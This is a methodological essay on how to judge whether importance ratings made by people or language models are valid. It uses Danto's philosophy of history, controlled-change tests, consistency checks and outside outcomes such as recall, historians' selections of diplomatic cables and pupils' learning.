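The naturalists of 1866 couldn't have known what Mendel's paper would lead to. In the 1960s, the philosopher Arthur Danto showed that even a perfectly informed observer would have this problem. He imagined an Ideal Chronicler who learns of every event as it happens, including people's thoughts, and writes everything down at once. In 1618 the Chronicler would have recorded that rebels threw royal officials out of a window in Prague, but couldn't have recorded that the Thirty Years War had begun, because that depended on how long the fighting would last. On the day Isaac Newton was born, the Chronicler couldn't have recorded that a great scientist had been born.

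Danto called such statements narrative sentences, which "refer to at least two time-separated events, and describe the earlier event" (quoted in Roth, 2012, *The Pasts*). Another of Danto's examples is that Aristarchus anticipated in 270 BC the theory that Copernicus published in 1543. Danto argues that historians can't do without these sentences. If he is right, even a complete record of the present leaves out much of what makes an event significant, and later events can keep adding to what is true of it.

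Northcott (2026), in *What did Danto show?*, agrees with this but doubts that it makes history different from science. For example, when a group of animals separates from the rest of its population, biologists may have to wait many generations to learn whether the split produced a new species. Northcott also distinguishes two reasons why observers can miss an event's significance. In 1618 the outcome was still unsettled, so no further research at the time could have revealed it. But when Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick searched a Welsh valley for fossils in 1831, they missed the marks that glaciers had left all around them because they weren't yet thinking in terms of glacial valleys.

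Both reasons apply to Mendel's paper. His results were in print, and a naturalist with the right ideas could have recognised their promise. But whether anyone would build on them was still unsettled. If the panel was rating the paper's promise, it missed something that was there to see. If it was rating the paper's eventual importance, then on Danto's view of time its rating was neither true nor false in 1866. (People who think that facts about the future are already settled would say that the rating was false but that nobody could have known.)

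Danto's argument doesn't affect the group account, because a group's attitude in 1866 was complete in 1866. It is strongest against the value account, since an event can keep affecting value for centuries. The ideal-judge account falls between them. Firth's observer would presumably know the future, if there are facts about it to know. Hume's judges don't, although he thinks their verdicts improve with time, as envy and fashion fade. He therefore takes the admiration that Homer still receives in Paris and London as better evidence of merit than any poet's popularity in his own day.

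No later date is guaranteed to be late enough to settle an event's importance, either. A researcher who compares ratings with an event's consequences after fifty years measures its importance over those fifty years, and the next fifty may change the result. Danto's argument doesn't imply that judgments made at the time are worthless. But BusinessLIVE's *Does only hindsight ultimately decide if events are historic?* (2019) reports a test in which the diplomatic cables rated highest were only slightly more likely than those rated lowest to enter a later historical collection.

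### A neglected paper and a lost recording

A private loss tests the accounts differently. Suppose a widower's answering machine breaks, and he loses the only recording of his wife's voice. The table shows what each account implies about this loss and about Mendel's paper.

| Account | Mendel's paper | The lost recording |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | High for anyone trying to understand inheritance, low for many other people | Very high for the widower, low for a stranger |
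| Group | Low for naturalists in 1866, high for biologists today | Depends on how the group regards such losses |
| Ideal judges | High if they know what followed, otherwise depends on whether they see its promise | High in the widower's life, low in the life of his town |
| Value | Depends on what the paper changed | High in the widower's life, negligible in the life of his town |

Today's high opinion of Mendel's paper may also be wrong, at least on the value account. In 1900 other botanists published similar results and drew attention to his. If they would have reached those results without him, the history of genetics might have been much the same had he never published. Kahane allows the difference something makes to be measured either by the value it actually brings about or by what would have been lost without it. The paper could be less important on the second measure than on the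 first. Even a unanimous panel of modern biologists could therefore be wrong, because it had assumed that Mendel's work made the difference just because it came first.

The correct rating for the lost recording depends on whose life the rating is about. A 9 for its importance to the widower and a 1 for its importance to his town can both be correct.

Impartial judges can take the widower's attachment to the recording into account. Ben-Moshe points out that Smith describes two ways of putting oneself in another person's place. A rater can imagine being himself in the widower's situation, or imagine being the widower in that situation. A rater who has never kept a recording of anyone might give the loss a 3 if he imagines being himself and a 9 if he imagines being the widower. Coll and colleagues told their raters to empathise with the person whose memories they rated, but we can't tell from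 the ratings alone which way each rater did this.

### Errors that don't require a true value

Some people reject all of these standards and say that importance has no true value. Even if they are right, an importance rating can still be faulty.

A rating of importance can rest on a false belief. Suppose a rater gives a fire a 9 because she thinks it destroyed a hospital, when it actually destroyed an empty warehouse. We don't need a theory of importance to see that something has gone wrong, and she would probably lower her rating once she learned the truth.

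Ratings can also contradict each other. Suppose a rater reads that 40 of a village's 100 residents died in a flood and rates its importance 7. Later he reads that 60 of the 100 survived the same flood and rates it 3. The two descriptions report the same outcome, so his rating changed even though neither the facts nor his values did.

We can calculate a minimum for the average size of such errors. If the flood does have a correct rating, v, then the two errors, |7 − v| and |3 − v|, must add up to at least 4, whatever v is, so their average is at least 2 points. Over many such pairs, the average error is at least half the average gap between the two ratings. Researchers can apply this test to a model without knowing any correct ratings or recruiting a panel. If there is no correct rating, the calculation no longer measures error, but the gap still shows that the wording changed the result while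 the event stayed the same.

Finally, a rating can conflict with the rater's own stated criteria. An editor might say that only the number of people affected counts, then rate a local bus crash with four injuries above a foreign one with forty. By her own standard, at least one of those ratings is wrong. A researcher could detect such errors by asking raters for their criteria first, then checking the ratings against them. A model's ratings can be checked against the criteria in its instructions in the same way.

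A subjectivist, who thinks that importance depends only on people's attitudes, can accept all these examples and still deny that the ratings themselves are wrong. In the fire example, the rater's false belief is about the building, and she can keep her 9 after learning the truth. The editor is no longer inconsistent if she admits that distance matters to her. The man who gave the flood two ratings only has to pick one. On this view, a rater who knows the facts, is consistent and follows her own standards makes no mistake, even if she rates a change in supermarket hours 10 and a famine 1.

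Hume would call that rating as absurd as saying a molehill is as high as Tenerife. The subjectivist can answer that the apparent absurdity only shows how many people share Hume's reaction. This answer is hard to refute without assuming a standard that the subjectivist rejects.

However, the answer rules out error in very few actual ratings. Raters often lack information and time, and many would change some of their numbers if someone showed them what they had missed. The answer also does little to rule out error by a language model. When a chatbot rates the widower's loss in order to decide what to remember, the rating stands in for his attitude, and there is a fact about how much the recording matters to him. A rating of 2 would be wrong even if he could never be wrong about his own attitude. A subjectivist could try to treat the model's output as an attitude of its own, but then the widower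 would have no reason to want his chatbot to use it.

### Whether agreement is all that validity could mean

If importance has no true value, a model has nothing to get right beyond people's ratings. This can seem to suggest that a valid judgment of importance is simply one that matches those ratings. Correlation with a panel would then measure validity directly, rather than just being evidence for it.

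If importance has no true value, it doesn't follow that agreement makes ratings valid. Under the definition Borsboom and colleagues proposed, a test can't be valid if the attribute it is meant to measure doesn't exist. The natural conclusion is then that no importance rating is valid, however closely people and models agree. Someone who wants to treat agreement as validity has to add that the ratings are meant to measure what people think. That is the group account, which does give importance a true value, namely the group's attitude.

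The group account supports treating agreement as validity if the panel represents the right group. The aims account supports it only if the panel's ratings reflect the aims of the person concerned, which usually means asking that person. On the ideal-judge account, matching a panel is enough only if its members are good judges, and even then a rating that differs from the panel's average may be acceptable. The value account doesn't support it at all, since even the best judges could be wrong.

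People who deny that importance has a true value can still want more from a rating than agreement. Suppose a panel reads that a dam has burst and unanimously rates the event 10, but the report is a hoax. A model that recognises the hoax rates the event 1. If the raters learned about the hoax, they would presumably lower their ratings too, and they could see that the model's rating was better than theirs without believing that importance has a true value.

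## Evidence other than agreement

If a panel rates the dam hoax 10 and a model rates it 1, a comparison with the panel counts the whole nine-point gap as the model's error, even if the panel is wrong. To detect the panel's errors, researchers need evidence that doesn't treat its ratings as the standard. They can change a fact in a description and see whether the model's rating changes, compare the model's ratings with its behavior in another task, check whether the ratings stay the same when the description is reworded, or compare them with some outcome outside the ratings.

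### Changing one fact at a time

Newspapers tend to report serious events in more dramatic language, so a model that responds only to dramatic language can rank ordinary news reports well. Researchers can detect such a model by changing the facts and the style separately, as in these four reports with ratings from 1 to 10, all invented.

| Report | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A burst pipe flooded a county records office on Tuesday. The water destroyed the only copies of 4,000 land deeds. | 7 | 4 |
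| A burst pipe flooded a county records office on Tuesday. The water destroyed the spare copies of 4,000 land deeds. | 3 | 4 |
| Filthy water roared through a county records office on Tuesday after a pipe burst. Horrified clerks watched it destroy the only copies of 4,000 land deeds. | 8 | 8 |
| Filthy water roared through a county records office on Tuesday after a pipe burst. Horrified clerks watched it destroy the spare copies of 4,000 land deeds. | 4 | 8 |

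Replacing "only" with "spare" doesn't change the length, the tone or the fame of the place. But the difference matters a great deal to the owners, who may be unable to prove they own their land if the only deed is gone. The replacement lowers model A's rating by 4 points in both styles and doesn't change model B's. Dramatic writing raises A's ratings by 1 point and B's by 4.

An ordinary test would hardly distinguish the two models. A newspaper would probably print the dramatic report of the serious loss and the plain report of the trivial one. Model A rates those two reports 8 and 3, and model B rates them 8 and 4.

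A model fails the test if swapping "only" for "spare" changes its rating no more than rating the same report again does, or if changing the style affects the rating as much as changing what happens to the deeds. Model B fails on both counts. Each report needs several ratings because they vary from run to run. If repeated ratings of one report have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single ratings has a standard deviation of 1.4, so a one-point gap could easily be chance. Averaging ten ratings of each report reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.45.

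One pair of reports also proves little, since a model might just be responding to the word "only". Researchers would need many pairs that vary different facts and express them in different ways. On 50 pairs, a model whose ratings didn't depend on the facts would rate the graver event higher in 32 or more of them only about 3% of the time. Even so, 32 would be a poor result if people found all 50 answers obvious.

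*LLMs on Trial* (2025) uses controlled changes to look for bias in models that act as judges. It alters one legally irrelevant fact at a time in real case documents and sends each version in a separate request, so the model can't compare them. It also separates bias from inaccuracy. Suppose two fires are the same size and the correct importance rating for both is 5. If a model gives 6 to the fire in the capital and 4 to the one in a village, it is off by one point each time, so a comparison of average error sizes would miss its bias toward the capital.

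Controlled changes can also rule out a suspected cause. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), length and style were the best observable predictors of how far two of Google's Gemma models differed in scoring a text. The researchers shortened the 24 texts with the most unusual gaps between the models' scores to a median of 69% of their length, keeping the technical claims and numbers. Separately, they removed hedging and emphasis without changing the length. Neither edit explained the gaps, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than about 0.2 standard deviations. So a correlation between importance ratings and the length of the description is a reason to run this kind of experiment, but it doesn't show that length affects the ratings.

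Someone still has to decide which facts bear on importance. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty in tests of grammar. These tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, but native speakers don't always perceive the contrast the designers intended, so the designers ask people to check the pairs. Having language models check them instead is cheaper but risks keeping the pairs that are easy for similar models.

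Controlled changes therefore rely on human judgment too, but the judgments are much easier. People who can't agree whether the flood deserves a 6 or an 8 can still agree that losing the only copies is worse than losing spare ones. However, a model may pass this test by getting the direction of every change right and still get the sizes wrong, or miss a fact that nobody thought to vary. Some changes are also hard to classify. Moving a strike from an obscure port to a famous one may change more than fame, because the famous port may handle more of a country's food.

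### What a model does with what it rates highly

Researchers can compare a model's importance ratings with what it includes in its summaries. A mismatch is a reason to doubt that both reflect what the model treats as important. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o's importance ratings for questions correlated at only 0.50 with how fully its summaries answered them, although both were fairly consistent over repeated runs (0.76 for the ratings and 0.98 for the summaries).

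Random variation therefore explains only a little of the mismatch. Correcting for it raises the correlation from 0.50 to 0.58 (0.50/√(0.76 × 0.98)). The last column of the table shows the corrected correlations for four of the models. The correction is approximate because the published figures are averages over four kinds of text.

| Model | Repeated ratings | Ratings with summaries | Corrected |
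|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

According to the paper, stronger models' ratings match their summaries better. The correction removes much of that trend, since the small Llama model then does as well as GPT-4o. The Llama model's ratings were noisier, but on average they seem to have been about as close to what its summaries contained as GPT-4o's ratings were to the contents of its own.

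The figure of 0.98 makes the models look much more consistent than they are. A baseline that picked text at random reached 0.92, presumably because each question's score is an average over 90 to 200 documents and some answers take up more of the text than others. When the researchers compared repeated summaries claim by claim, each model's agreement with itself was only about 0.75 to 0.80, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is still fairly consistent.

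A mismatch between a model's ratings and its summaries doesn't show which is at fault. GPT-4o's ratings were closer to the experts' ratings than its summaries were, so if the experts are right, the summaries are more likely to be at fault. The study has no human figure to compare with 0.50, because the experts rated the questions but didn't write summaries. People's summaries might match their own ratings no better, since some information they call essential may take up too much room in a short summary.

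A test for events could avoid that last problem by making each memory kept take up one of a fixed number of places. Researchers could give a model twelve memories, let it keep three, and check whether it keeps the ones it rated highest. If it rated a penicillin allergy 9 and a favourite parking space 4 but kept the parking space, a developer would know not to infer its behaviour from its ratings. A perfect match would show only that the ratings and the choices follow the same preference, so a model that favoured gloomy events in both would pass.

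### Stability and the depression study

Checking whether a model's ratings agree with one another requires no human raters. *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) tested whether such checks provide any evidence about validity. Lin used 189 interviews with adults who had already filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire on eight symptoms of depression. Eleven open models read the interviews and estimated the participants' answers. Lin combined the models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring methods to produce 880 raters, then compared each one's scores with the participants' own.

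The measure of validity was the AUC, the chance that a rater scores a random participant who reached the questionnaire's screening threshold higher than a random one who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 880 raters' AUCs ranged from 0.34 to 0.88.

Lin then calculated how well several checks predicted the AUC. Internal consistency measures how strongly a rater's scores for the eight symptoms correlate with each other. The table gives the correlations with AUC, including those from a second set of 86 interviews.

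| Check | Across all raters | Within one model (median) | Second set: across, within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | 0.02 | 0.51 | −0.06, 0.34 |
| Agreement across rewordings of the request | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67, 0.59 |

Internal consistency was high for most raters, with a median of 0.91 out of 1, but it did not help distinguish good raters from bad ones across models. Lin's explanation is that a model can form one overall impression of a participant and apply it to all eight symptoms, whether or not the impression is right. The same could happen with importance. A model whose overall impression of an event is that it is alarming may give it high ratings for the number of people affected, the seriousness of the harm and the duration, and these ratings would be consistent even if they were wrong.

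Agreement across rewordings was much more informative, but it worked better as a warning than as a way to choose a rater. For each model, Lin picked the version whose scores changed least when the wording changed. In the second set of interviews, this version beat the model's median version for 9 of the 11 models. For only 5 models, it also beat a plain default that used the questionnaire's own wording and answers in digits.

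There are several reasons to doubt that the result carries over to importance. Lin could discover the link between stability and validity only because the participants had filled in a questionnaire. Importance has no such score, so nobody can check whether the link holds there. (The questionnaire is itself a self-report and not a diagnosis, but it is far more than anyone has for importance.)

The link between stability and accuracy may also depend on including some very poor raters. The letter A stood for "not at all" in one answer format and "nearly every day" in another. Switching between them changed the share of participants that a model flagged as depressed by a median of 21 percentage points, and by as much as 85. A model that handles letters poorly will be both unstable and inaccurate. Lin used models with up to 21 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Among stronger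 models that all handle letters well, stability may vary too little to predict accuracy, and the remaining errors may be stable.

Rewording a request about importance can also change the question. "How much does this matter to her?" and "How significant is this event?" may have different correct answers, in which case a good rater should give different ratings. Lin's instructions varied too, but they all referred to the same eight symptoms over the same two weeks.

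Whatever quality a model rates, instability across wordings limits how valid its ratings can be. If its importance ratings under two wordings correlate at r, the two sets' correlations with true importance can't average more than √((1 + r)/2), assuming that both wordings ask about the same thing and that it has a true value. With r = 0.20, the limit is 0.77, so the two sets can't both be excellent measures of importance.

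### What readers remember

Outside outcomes are the closest substitute for the missing questionnaire. Each one, though, may be either importance itself or something that usually but not always accompanies it.

How well people remember an event is one possible source of evidence about its importance. *Event Causality Is Key to Computational Story Understanding* (Sun, Chao and Li, 2023) reports that the psychologists Tom Trabasso and Paul van den Broek found in 1985 that people recall story events with more causal connections better and also judge them more important. These connections are easy to count in a short story. In one of the paper's examples, a man lies down for a nap, his cat jumps on his stomach, the jump wakes him, he pets the cat, and the cat naps beside him. The jump has three connections, because the nap made it possible and it led to both the waking and the petting. No other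 event has more than two, so readers should recall the jump best and rate it most important.

Researchers can compare a model's ratings with the number of connections each event has and the share of readers who recall it, neither of which requires anyone to rate importance. In *Causal networks versus goal hierarchies in summarizing text*, van den Broek and Trabasso (1986) used a third measure of a statement's importance, whether people included it in a summary.

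The direction of the causal connections may matter too. *Causal Connections Predict Event Memory* (Parra and Radvansky, 2026) cites earlier evidence that people remember events with many consequences better than events with many causes. That fits the idea that an event is important because of what it leads to.

Recall also depends on how a story is told. Born (2025), in *Investigating the Differential Effects of Narrativization and Causal Structure of Stories*, wrote versions of four stories that were high or low in narrative style and high or low in causal structure. People recalled more words and details from the versions high in narrative style, but causal structure made no significant difference. This is compatible with the 1985 result, because Born varied whole texts, whereas Trabasso and van den Broek compared events within a story. An exploratory analysis in Born's study also found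 no significant recall advantage for causally central information, but four stories may be too few to detect one.

The type of memory test also matters. Georgiou, Can and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Study of Human Memory for Meaningful Narratives*, gave each of eight stories, 18 to 130 clauses long, to about 200 people. Half retold the story, and the other half said whether particular clauses had been in it. People were most likely to retell the clauses that a summary would need. But they recognised rarely retold clauses nearly as often as frequently retold ones. Scrambling the story made retelling much worse but hardly affected recognition. A researcher who measured only recognition might conclude that importance has little to do with memory.

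Recall is related to importance but differs from it, since people can forget tax deadlines and remember jokes. Recall may also share the human raters' biases, because a vivid detail could raise both a rating and the chance of recall. Ratings that predict recall are useful to a storyteller, but less useful to someone deciding which letters to answer.

### Diplomatic cables and later historians

In *Predicting history*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) compared how important diplomatic cables seemed at the time with how important historians considered them decades later, to test Danto's argument that an event's significance depends partly on later events. The US State Department and its embassies exchanged the 1,952,029 cables between 1973 and 1979. Historians later chose 1,723 of them, or 0.09%, for the department's official record of American foreign policy.

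The diplomats never rated the cables' importance, so the researchers estimated it from 22 markings, such as secrecy, urgency and whether a cable required the president's attention. Two historians who knew the period read hundreds of cables and weighted each marking, and a cable's score was the sum of its markings' weights. The table shows how well a cut-off on that score picked out the chosen cables when the researchers mixed them with different numbers of others. The last column is the F1 score for picking every cable, calculated from the proportions.

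| Other cables for each chosen one | F1 for the score | F1 for picking everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 1,132 (the full collection) | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The markings are equally informative in every row, but F1 drops because there are more ordinary cables to mistake for historic ones. Suppose a rule catches 80% of important events and wrongly picks 10% of the rest. If half the events are important, eight out of nine of its picks are right. With 1,132 ordinary events for each important one, it makes more than 100 wrong picks for each right one. An importance model that does well on a balanced test set can therefore be useless as a filter for real messages.

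In the full collection, the highest-scoring cables were four percentage points more likely to enter the record than the lowest-scoring ones. Their chance of about 4% was some 45 times the overall rate. The diplomats' markings contained information about what historians would value, but far too little to identify which individual cables would enter the record.

The researchers also trained a model on the cables' text and markings, using the historians' choices for 1973 to 1978, and tested it on those from 1979. The historians had chosen 168 of that year's about 321,700 cables.

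| | Score from markings | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Cables picked | 770 | 200 |
| Picks that historians also chose | 17 | 27 |
| Chosen cables missed | 151 | 141 |

A random selection of 200 cables from that year would contain, on average, 0.1 of the cables historians chose. The model's 200 contained 27, but it still missed 84% of the chosen cables. Its 173 false alarms may be less bad than they look, because 83 concerned the same subjects as its correct picks, and historians wouldn't include every cable about one negotiation. The marking-based score's top false alarms were almost always secret and often urgent. One of the trained model's worst misses was an unclassified administrative cable about a policy against hiring gay people, which historians now see as part of an important change in gay rights.

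The historians' choices are a closer measure of importance than recall is, because judging historical importance was the historians' job and they knew what had followed. But the historians are another panel, working for the State Department and with limited space. On the group account, their choices show what these historians regarded as important. On the value account, the choices are evidence from better-informed judges who could still be wrong. The choices may also depend on the markings, if historians were more likely to look at a cable that someone had marked for the president.

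Researchers can't simply repeat the study with a current language model, because its training text would already cover the Iranian Revolution. They would have to collect ratings of today's events and wait to see which prove important, or use a model whose training text ends before the events it rates.

### Expert ratings and pupils' learning

Expert ratings and an outside outcome can also support different conclusions. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of maths lessons for nine- to eleven-year-olds on seven aspects of teaching. They compared the models' ratings with those of trained experts who had watched videos of the lessons, and with how much each teacher's pupils had learned. The measure of learning, value added, compares pupils' progress over a year with the progress expected from their earlier results and circumstances.

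For each comparison, the researchers checked whether the two sources put each pair of lessons in the same order. If there are no ties, Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Ratings from models that agreed more with the experts did not track pupils' learning any better, and in many cases they were more negatively related to it. The models also agreed with one another more than with the experts. Counting only the cases in which three models gave the same rating often made the relation to learning worse, which suggests that the models rated teaching by the same mistaken standard. Choosing a different model or prompt was unlikely to help much, since those choices reliably accounted for only 15% of the error.

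A few older or smaller models matched the learning measure slightly better but agreed less with experts. Hardy and Kim suspect that these models didn't follow the instructions and instead picked up superficial features that happened to correlate with learning in this sample.

A model's correlation with a panel and the panel's correlation with an outcome only loosely determine the model's correlation with that outcome. In Hardy and Kim's study, closer agreement with the panel brought a model no closer to the outcome. That outcome is noisy, since value added describes a teacher's whole year and each rating describes part of one lesson. Even a perfect judge of lessons would correlate only modestly with value added. Hardy and Kim acknowledge this, and that the lessons all come from two school grades in the United States. But noise alone would pull the models' results towards zero. It wouldn't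 explain why closer agreement with experts so often went with a more negative relation to learning, unless the pattern is a coincidence of this sample.

Learning is the purpose of teaching, so it is arguably the right standard for judging a lesson. It has no direct connection to the importance of events, but the study is still relevant because experts on importance could be in the same position as experts on teaching, and almost nobody has checked whether they are.

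### A worked validation

Suppose a home-care agency wants a model to rate the entries in its patients' care diaries so that nurses can read the most important ones first. The agency defines importance as how much an entry matters to the patient's health over the next 30 days. It tests the model on 2,000 entries that carers wrote after the model's training ended. Nobody who treats the patients sees the ratings during the test, because if a nurse changed a treatment in response to a rating, that rating would affect the outcome it was supposed to predict.

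A panel of five nurses rates the entries without seeing the model's answers. After 30 days, doctors who have seen neither set of ratings find 40 entries that led to a change of treatment. For comparison, the agency also runs a program that only counts alarming words, and uses it to rate entries and choose which ones go into a handover note. All the figures are invented.

| Check | Model | Word counter | Claim that the model's result would license |
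|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the nurses' mean (ceiling 0.83) | 0.70 | 0.48 | It predicts how similar nurses would order similar entries |
| Pairs in which one changed fact makes an entry graver | 57 of 60 right | 0 of 60 right | Its ratings respond to the kinds of fact in the pairs |
| Average change when only the style becomes alarming | 0.4 points | 3 points | Alarming language has little effect on its ratings |
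| Correlation between ratings and what its handover notes keep | 0.75 | 1.00 | Its ratings are a fair guide to what its notes will contain |
| Correlation between ratings under different wordings | 0.93 | 1.00 | Its ratings depend little on how the agency words the request |
| Treatment-changing entries among its top 100 | 28 of 40 | 9 of 40 | Its ratings help nurses find entries that will change treatment |

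The word counter has perfect scores for stability and for consistency with its own notes, and it predicts the nurses' ratings about as well as a sixth nurse would. Only the controlled changes and the outcome show how poor it is, so an agency that ran just the cheap checks might have bought it.

The agency should read each of the model's three failures on the pairs. If all three involved drugs that are dangerous together, nurses shouldn't rely on the ratings for medication changes, even though the total is excellent.

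A random choice of 100 entries would contain about two of the 40 that changed treatment, so the 28 in the model's top 100 are strong evidence that its ratings are useful. With only 40 such entries, the 95% confidence interval for the share the model finds runs from about 55% to 82%. The nurses' top 100 contained 24. Six of the 40 were only in the model's top 100, and two were only in the nurses'. If the model and the nurses were equally good at finding these entries, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 29% of the time, so the agency can't yet claim that the model is better than the panel.

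None of these results supports a fixed cut-off, such as phoning a doctor about every entry rated 8 or more. Lin found that two models with almost the same AUC, 0.81 and 0.80, would have flagged 24 and 80 people out of 100. The agency would have to count how many calls its cut-off produces and how many of them a doctor considers necessary.

A change of treatment is also related to, but not the same as, what the agency set out to measure. Some entries matter to a patient's health although no treatment could help, and doctors sometimes change a treatment for no good reason. The agency could reduce this problem by having the doctors record harm as well as treatment. It would still have even weaker evidence that the model can identify what matters to the patients themselves. To test that, the agency would have to ask the patients, because the death of an old friend might matter more to a patient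 than anything else in the diary and change no prescription.
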